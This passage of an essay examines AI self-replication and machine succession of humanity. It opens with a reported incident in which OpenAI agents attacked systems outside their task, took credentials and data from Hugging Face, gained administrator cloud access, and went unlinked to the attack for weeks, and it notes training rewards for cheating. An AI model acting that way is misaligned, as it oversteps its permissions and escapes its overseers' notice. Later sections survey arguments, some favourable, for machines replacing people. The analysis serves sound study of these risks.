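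OpenAI also found in preliminary experiments that the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than one per cent of its original level when they ran with the software and standing instructions that customers get. If that result holds up, the behaviour depended heavily on the agents' circumstances. Training also contributed, as OpenAI reports that models had earned rewards for cheating and for probing their surroundings, and that both became more common as training went on.

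The agents did not seem to value their own survival much either. METR describes agents that risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the rest. One still had a very large computing budget left but agreed to stop when others urged it to, writing, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It expected to fail its task whatever it did, so continuing had little value to it. Omohundro's chess robot would make the same choice if switching itself off led to more chess.

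Another agent, which had started the message board, gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer could continue the work, so the first agent did not need to copy itself. OpenAI had already started tens of thousands of agents.

### Whether they tried to copy their weights

The motives METR identified in its analysis do not include copying model weights. OpenAI's account of the intrusion describes agents taking credentials, private code and datasets from Hugging Face, but no attempt to copy weights.

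This is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR's investigators were not looking for such attempts. They ran twelve searches across the transcripts for behaviour such as deceiving people or tampering with records, but none concerned weights. Their investigation also covered events only up to 13 July, so it missed the events of 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. They would have had a better chance of finding OpenAI's weights there than at Hugging Face.

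OpenAI later said that its new safeguards included tighter control of access to model weights. This is a sensible precaution whether or not any agent had tried to obtain the weights.

The incident reduced the number of copies of the main model. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped running that model and the models derived from it. The company moved the weights into restricted storage and removed the copies that researchers had been using.

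### Cases that nobody would see

There is no confirmed case of a deployed AI system copying its own weights unasked, but OpenAI's experience suggests that people cannot be relied on to notice one. Its agents began leaving one another notes in May 2026. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a test in which agents were using an improvised message board, but decided the test could continue. The company did not link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

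OpenAI had detailed records and a security team, which someone running a downloaded model at home usually lacks. A company that notices something may prefer not to publish it. Known cases also tend to be conspicuous. People discovered the Morris worm quickly because it overloaded their machines, but a program that made a few copies and used little power might run for a long time before anyone noticed.

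When people catch an agent, its motive may still be unclear, because its chain of thought may not reveal everything that caused its actions. METR's investigators also had far too much of it to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any. The Decoder reports that METR thinks investigators should also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. That question was outside the scope of METR's investigation.

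Most systems also lack the means to copy themselves, since they cannot access their own weights or a second computer able to run them. Suppose a million agents are running, one in a thousand has access to both, and one in a thousand of those would make a copy without being told to. We should then expect one attempt. If people notice half of all attempts and publish half of those they notice, there is about a 78 per cent chance that the public will hear of none. With a hundred million agents and the same rates, we should expect about 25 published cases, and hearing of none would be strong evidence that fewer than one in a thousand of the agents with access would copy themselves without being told to.

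## Claims that machines will succeed humanity

Even if no AI system ever copied itself unasked, machines could still take humanity's place. They might become the dominant intelligent beings on Earth while people lived on under them, or they might become the only ones. Either outcome would count as *succession*, and writers have described at least four routes to it:

- Machines seek to multiply and crowd people out.
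- The kinds of machine that spread best become common, whatever they want.
- People go on building machines and hand more and more power to them.
- Machines design their own successors, until people have no part in the work.

The argument that machines have no evolved wish to reproduce counts only against the idea that they will seek to multiply, and even there it is incomplete, since a machine might make copies as a means to some other goal. The best-known predictions that machines will succeed humanity depend mostly on other ways this could happen.

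### Butler's watches and clover

Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed in June 1863, mixes jokes with a serious argument. He jokes that people would like nothing better than to see "a fertile union between two steam engines". In the serious argument, he treats machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever, and suggests that usefulness to people has shaped them as natural selection shapes animals and plants. His example is the watch, which developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. If everyone came to prefer watches, he argues, clocks would die out as the prehistoric reptiles did.

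This is a breeder scenario, because people decide which machines exist. Butler expected the birth of new machines to remain "always in our hands". He allowed that machines might eventually acquire reproductive organs, since people have an interest in providing them, but his prediction doesn't depend on it. He also expected the machines that would rule the world to be free of jealousy, greed and ambition, with the contentment of "a spirit that knows no wants", so they would have no drives at all. People would live under them much as horses and dogs live under us, and he thought the machines would probably treat people well.

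In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler considered the objection that machines don't really reproduce, because people make them do it. He replied that red clover depends on the bumblebee to carry its pollen, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The comparison shows that reproduction doesn't require a motive to reproduce, since clover wants nothing and the bee wants only food, yet together they produce more clover. It is less convincing about control, because a bee can't decide that there is too much clover, while people can stop making a machine, and the Erewhonians destroy most of theirs.

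Butler recommends the same remedy in his letter, and adds that if people find it impossible, they must already be slaves. This doesn't follow, because people can depend on a technology without being governed by it, as a city depends on its sewers. AI systems differ from sewers and Victorian steam engines because people increasingly let them make decisions.

If people handed over 5 per cent of their remaining decisions to machines each year, machines would be making half of all those decisions after 14 years and nine-tenths after 45. People might not notice a takeover in any particular year. A contributor to *Alignment and succession*, a debate on the internet forum LessWrong, points out that people could lose power in this way without anyone violating their property rights. In the contributor's version, researchers get the powerful AI they want, which then achieves its own goals. But people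 could lose power even to an AI without goals, as long as owners kept finding its decisions better or cheaper than their own.

People who delegate decisions to machines keep their power as long as they can take those decisions back, as an owner can dismiss a manager. They might lose that ability because they no longer had the skills to make the decisions themselves, or because competitors that still used machines would ruin them if they tried.

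### Moravec's genetic takeover

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that people inherit both genes and culture, and that culture changes much faster and depends more and more on machines. He predicted that machines would eventually know enough to handle "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help". Culture would then pass from one generation of machines to the next and would no longer need human genes.

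Moravec called this a "genetic takeover", a phrase the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had used for his theory that the first replicators were clay crystals. In that theory, nucleic acids such as RNA began as useful additions to the clay and eventually replaced it, which could happen without either the clay or the RNA wanting it.

Moravec presents reproduction as something machines will be able to do. He explains the takeover by competition, writing that DNA will have lost an evolutionary race. This fits the route in which machines spread by selection. If only some machines maintain and replace themselves, those are the ones that will remain. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn of much the same process, which Moravec was inclined to welcome. This process can't begin until machines reproduce outside human control.

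Moravec also writes that evolution is blind but that people have acquired enough foresight to guide it a little, and he argues that they should use this foresight to produce beings with still more of it. If people can guide evolution towards machine successors, they can presumably also guide it away from them, which is a reason to doubt that machines will inevitably succeed humanity.

### Sutton's four steps

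Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped to found reinforcement learning. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued for succession in four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to superintelligence.
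4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that either AI or humans augmented by AI will inevitably succeed humanity. Augmented humans could be our descendants in the ordinary sense, so the argument would not show that machines will replace humanity even if every step were true.

The first step matters because a united humanity could decide to stop. But countries that disagree about nearly everything have still agreed on particular limits, such as the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. AI would be harder to restrict. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic point out that companies could hide the training of a model far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo, and that whoever continued in secret might take the lead.

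Sutton's fourth step is the weakest. The physicists who designed the first atomic bombs were highly intelligent, but they didn't decide how governments used the bombs. An intelligent machine could gain power by seeking it or by receiving it from people. If Sutton means that machines will seek power, Pinker and Hawkins can reply that being intelligent doesn't make a machine want it. If he means that people will hand it over, his argument becomes much like Butler's, and he needs a reason to think that the machines' owners won't keep the power themselves.

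Sutton does not expect the machines that succeed humanity to reproduce. He describes people, animals and plants as replicators, meaning that they can make more of their kind without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, produce intelligent children without knowing what intelligence is. He says we are now entering an age of design, in which people understand the intelligent things they build and can therefore change them at will. Future AIs "may not be replicated at all", he says, because other AIs will design them. He ranks this change with the formation of stars, planets and life. His prediction that machines will succeed us therefore does not depend on their reproducing.

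He separates replication from design too sharply, at least for present systems. Engineers design the training of a language model, but they understand the resulting weights poorly. People also copy designed things all the time. Once an AI had designed a good successor, running a thousand copies of it would take much less effort than designing a thousand different ones.

Earlier in the interview, Sutton says that an AI that obtained more computing power could use it to become more capable, or to send out a copy to learn about something new and report back. Even a world of designed minds might therefore contain many copies, made because they were useful. Sutton warns that sending out copies could be dangerous, because what a copy brought back might contain viruses or hidden goals that took over the original.

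### When an AI designs the next one

Anthropic uses the term *recursive self-improvement* for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. It says that this has not happened and is not inevitable, but might come soon. It supports this last claim with measurements of its models, and it made most of those measurements itself. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic also gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

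Models are less good at deciding what to try. Anthropic collected 129 cases where a researcher had chosen a poor next step, showed models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. In 64 per cent of cases, another Claude model, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's. But in a second test, using 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. In another experiment, Claude agents did far better than two human researchers on an open problem in AI safety, though people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it.

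Claude does this work because people ask it to, and it doesn't have to want a successor. A wish to survive might even hinder the work, since a model that cared about its own future would have a reason to delay its replacement. In this case, the lack of drives could make succession easier, though sceptics cite it as an obstacle.

Whether designing a successor counts as reproduction depends on how closely the new model resembles the old one. An architect isn't the parent of a house, because the house doesn't resemble her. If the old model wrote the new one's training material and graded its answers, the new model would probably share many of the old one's tendencies, though it wouldn't be a copy. That resemblance would satisfy Lewontin's condition of heredity.

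Machines could also inherit faults. Anthropic worries that rare misbehaviour in today's models might compound as models build their successors. For example, if a model misbehaved in one task in 10,000 and each successor did so twice as often as the model that built it, the tenth successor would misbehave in about one task in ten. If checks by people or other models halved the rate with each new version instead, the tenth successor would misbehave in about one task in ten million.

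If each model in a line replaces the last, the number of models does not grow, and selection does not act on them because there is only one line. Machines could still succeed humanity through such a line, even if only one machine ever existed at a time.

### Rainey's merger of people and AI

Paul Rainey, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Germany, has described a future in which machines absorb people rather than replace them. Biologists call it an *evolutionary transition in individuality* when things that used to reproduce separately become parts of something that reproduces as a whole. The cells of animals and plants, for example, descend from a merger between two microbes. Rainey thinks people and AI could merge too.

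Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines that such a transition might begin with a simple rule that each child receives an AI device loaded with algorithms from its parents' devices. Families would then pass on a combination of person and AI, and combinations that worked well could leave more descendants. The AI would not need the desire or ability to reproduce, because somebody would copy the files whenever a child was born.

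Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) compares this with two other possibilities. A central AI that never replicated could influence which people had children, but it would not form part of a new individual, because nothing would pass on person and AI together. Alternatively, AI systems could reproduce and evolve independently and later become people's partners, as the two microbes did. Of the three possibilities, only this one requires AI lineages that reproduce independently, and even those could arise by selection without any wish to reproduce.

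Selection among families would be very slow. A rare type with a 10 per cent advantage needs 73 generations to become the majority, or about 2,000 years at 28 years per human generation, while companies replace their AI models every few months. These updates also weaken heredity. If a company gives all its customers the same new model on the same day, a child's AI will resemble a stranger's as much as a parent's, except for any personal data the family has passed on.

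Businesses might change faster. Rainey notes that they compete but don't normally reproduce. If a company's routines and knowledge were stored in an AI system, its owners could copy the system, set it up elsewhere and hire new staff, who would keep their jobs only if they followed its instructions. Successful companies would then have offspring that resembled them. Franchises already spread in a similar way through manuals and training courses, but an AI could carry over far more of a business than a manual can.

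People might not control the combination. One of the two ancient microbes gave rise to the cell nucleus, which holds most of the genes. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost nearly all of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, even though they had created the AI. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, which he wrote with Michael Hochberg, describes a combination in which people would supply reproduction and energy while AI became the centre of information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). Hochberg says there that such a change wouldn't necessarily be threatening, because earlier transitions produced more complex and stable forms of life, although the parts lost their autonomy. That is little comfort, because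 people, unlike mitochondria, can mind losing their autonomy.

Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* describes the emergence of AI as a major evolutionary transition. The first feature it lists for such transitions is that things that once replicated independently can now replicate only as parts of a whole, but people can still have children without AI. Even if humans and AI did reproduce as a unit, that unit might not have a mind of its own, so Shi (2026) asks in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* what more it would need to be a single thinking individual.

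### Chips, power and repair

Machines that outlived humanity would have to keep their hardware working. Copying a model's file takes minutes, but every copy needs chips to run on, and chips eventually fail. If a tenth of the world's working AI chips failed each year and nobody made more, half would be gone within seven years and fewer than 1 per cent would be left after 44.

A self-sustaining population of machines would need power stations and power lines, and robots to repair both. It would also need mines, refineries, transport, chip factories, and factories to make the equipment used in chip factories. Its robots would have to be able to build and repair other robots.

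Chip-making is probably the hardest of these. The most advanced chips depend on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. A robot workforce would have to do the work of those suppliers and of their suppliers.

Parts of machine manufacturing already run with few people. Overhead robots carry silicon wafers around modern chip factories, and companies are testing humanoid robots in warehouses and car plants. The Japanese company Fanuc has for years used robots to assemble other robots, reportedly for weeks at a time without anyone present. But Fanuc gets many of the parts from other companies, and people maintain the factory. No one appears to have shown that robots can maintain a chip factory without people, let alone build one.

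Engineers who studied a proposed self-copying factory on the Moon for NASA in 1980 ran into the same difficulty. They thought it might make more than nine-tenths of its own material from lunar soil, but expected to send it the parts that were hardest to make, including computer chips. They called these "vitamin parts", because an organism needs only a little of each vitamin but can't do without it. Whoever supplied the chips could have stopped the factory from multiplying by withholding them.

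More intelligent AI could speed up some of the work much more than the rest. A rule from computing called Amdahl's law, which Anthropic applies to its own organisation, gives the overall effect:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. If a new chip factory takes five years, and AI does the planning and design, which take up 30 per cent of that time, a hundred times faster, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.7 + 0.003), or about 1.4. The factory still takes about three and a half years. To build it much faster, AI would also have to speed up the construction, which would require better robots.

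Experts disagree about how soon that will happen. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) believe that AI is a long way from supplying its own energy, unless it becomes able to produce advanced robots from scratch. Anthropic expects that robotics might follow quickly once AI can improve itself, though it also says shortages of chips and electricity could slow AI down. Hawkins estimated that a factory that builds factories is more than a century away. That estimate now looks rather confident, but his reason for it, the length of the supply chain, is still a good one.

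This obstacle applies to a world without people. As long as machines depend on human industry, an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working. But machines could still become dominant, because an AI that controlled money could pay people to mine ore and repair power lines, just as employers have power over the workers they depend on. The obstacle may also be temporary, since companies have their own reasons to automate mines and factories. If they succeed, they will have unintentionally built what a machine population would need.

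### Cases for stepping aside

A prediction that machines will succeed humanity leaves open whether that would be good. Sutton thinks people should feel proud of such a succession, and in his talk *The future of AI* he calls for courage and "a sense of adventure". He told Patel that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring or as strangers. Patel replied that kinship wouldn't settle much, because the Nazis were human too, and nobody would happily hand the future to a generation of them. Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. That condition is demanding, because AI companies have not asked most people whether they want successors.

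In *Life revolution scenario*, Hiroshi Yamakawa and Yutaka Matsuo argue that humans can't safely control increasingly powerful technology because they are intelligent beings that multiply exponentially. They propose handing control to a society of digital life, which they think could be sustained indefinitely. Their proposal requires digital beings to limit their own numbers, so an urge to multiply would make them worse successors.

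In *After the Humans are Gone*, the philosopher Eric Dietrich makes a moral case for replacing humanity with machines. He argues that people are driving other species to extinction and that much of their cruelty to one another has evolutionary causes. He cites evidence that having a stepfather is the best predictor of whether a child will be abused or killed, and compares this with langur monkeys, among which a new dominant male kills the infants his predecessor fathered. Dietrich doubts that education can remove such tendencies. He proposes that we build machines with only our good qualities, which he calls "Homo sapiens 2.0", and then allow ourselves to die out.

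Scientists dispute some of Dietrich's evolutionary explanations, but even if those explanations are right, he is too pessimistic about education and institutions. Homicide rates in western Europe have fallen at least tenfold since the late Middle Ages, much too fast for genetic change to explain. Machines might also have vices, since they could learn cruelty from human writing, and competition could make them ruthless.

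Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* gives a more careful argument that doesn't depend on humanity being wicked. Shiller assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds with any morally important quality that natural minds have, including consciousness, and that leaving out our vices will be fairly easy. He then defends the principle that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who will exist.

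Shiller derives the principle from a widely accepted one, that we shouldn't benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain. Our choices affect who is born, so people who live in a ruined climate might not have existed if we had acted differently, and can't say that we made them worse off. He argues that if ruining the climate is still wrong, it must be because we chose a future with less well-being over one with more. In that case, we also have a reason to choose artificial beings whose lives would be much better than human lives and who would use fewer resources.

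Shiller rules out force. He imagines that people would have fewer and fewer children, and that the last people would have artificial beings for company. He does not claim that anyone has a strict duty to take part. He answers those who would rather improve human beings by arguing that building new minds is probably easier than repairing bodies that were never meant to be easy to fix. Some people also object that diversity matters, and he replies that artificial beings could vary more than people do and that small human communities could remain.

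He accepts that it is very reasonable to doubt whether we could ever know that a machine was conscious. This doubt matters more than he allows. Suppose that the Earth's resources could support people with a total well-being of 50, or machines with a total of 180 if they were conscious and zero if they weren't. Replacing people would raise expected well-being if the chance that the machines were conscious was above about 28 per cent. Few people would accept human extinction at those odds. They have a good reason to refuse, because extinction is permanent, while a society that waited could learn more about consciousness and still choose replacement later.

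Lavazza and Vilaça hold that humanity has intrinsic value and that we should try to prevent its extinction. They would create artificial successors only if something else threatened humanity with extinction, to save part of what would otherwise be lost. They do not regard the ability to create successors as a reason to accept extinction.

The political scientist Charles Rubin rejects replacement more completely in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a 2003 essay in The New Atlantis. He argues that we can't judge a world of self-designed machines by human standards, because they may care about none of the things we do. Our lemur-like ancestors could not have imagined a good human life, he argues, and we have far more in common with them than with machines. He adds that evolutionary theory doesn't require a species to give way to a more intelligent one. This is a good reply to anyone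 who treats succession as evolution's next stage, but it doesn't refute Shiller, who appeals to well-being and assumes that we can choose what our successors are like. That assumption looks doubtful, because the agent in the coin game learned a goal that its designers had not chosen.

### Would machines have anything to continue?

People who welcome succession tend to see the machines' lack of evolved drives as an advantage. Rubin quotes Moravec's complaint that he has "very insistent drives" which take enormous effort to satisfy. Butler's machines are calm because they want nothing, and Dietrich's have no inherited urge to harm one another.

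A being without any wants would have no reason to prefer one future to another. Dietrich considers a version of this objection, which he calls Weinberg's Problem. It is named after the physicist Steven Weinberg, who wrote that the more comprehensible the universe seems, the more pointless it also seems. Dietrich's machines would receive a complete scientific outlook from us without ever having believed myths, such as that thunder was a god's hammer. They would have feelings but would never feel awe. According to the objection, they would therefore produce no art or profound science, and they might improve themselves until they were a race of Buddhas and then reasonably stop.

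Dietrich replies that some questions would still amaze the machines, such as why consciousness exists and what makes an action right. Philosophers have worked on these for more than two thousand years, and he expects the machines to do no better and to wonder why. This is plausible only if the machines are curious. A machine could lack an answer and not care, like a pocket calculator when someone divides by zero.

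Dietrich wants machine successors to be curious and kind but not cruel, so he does want them to have some drives. Shiller likewise imagines artificial beings that fall in love and care deeply about one another. Natural selection gave people the capacity for love and curiosity as well as for cruelty, and machines would not have the good qualities just because they lacked an evolutionary history. Somebody would have to give them those qualities, or they would have to acquire them in training.

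Such machines could have something to continue without wishing to reproduce. People without children start libraries and plant trees that will outlive them. A machine that cared about an unfinished proof, or about another machine, would have a reason to keep itself going or to make sure that something else carried on. A machine that cared about nothing could still displace people by any of the routes that need no motive, but no one would gain from it.
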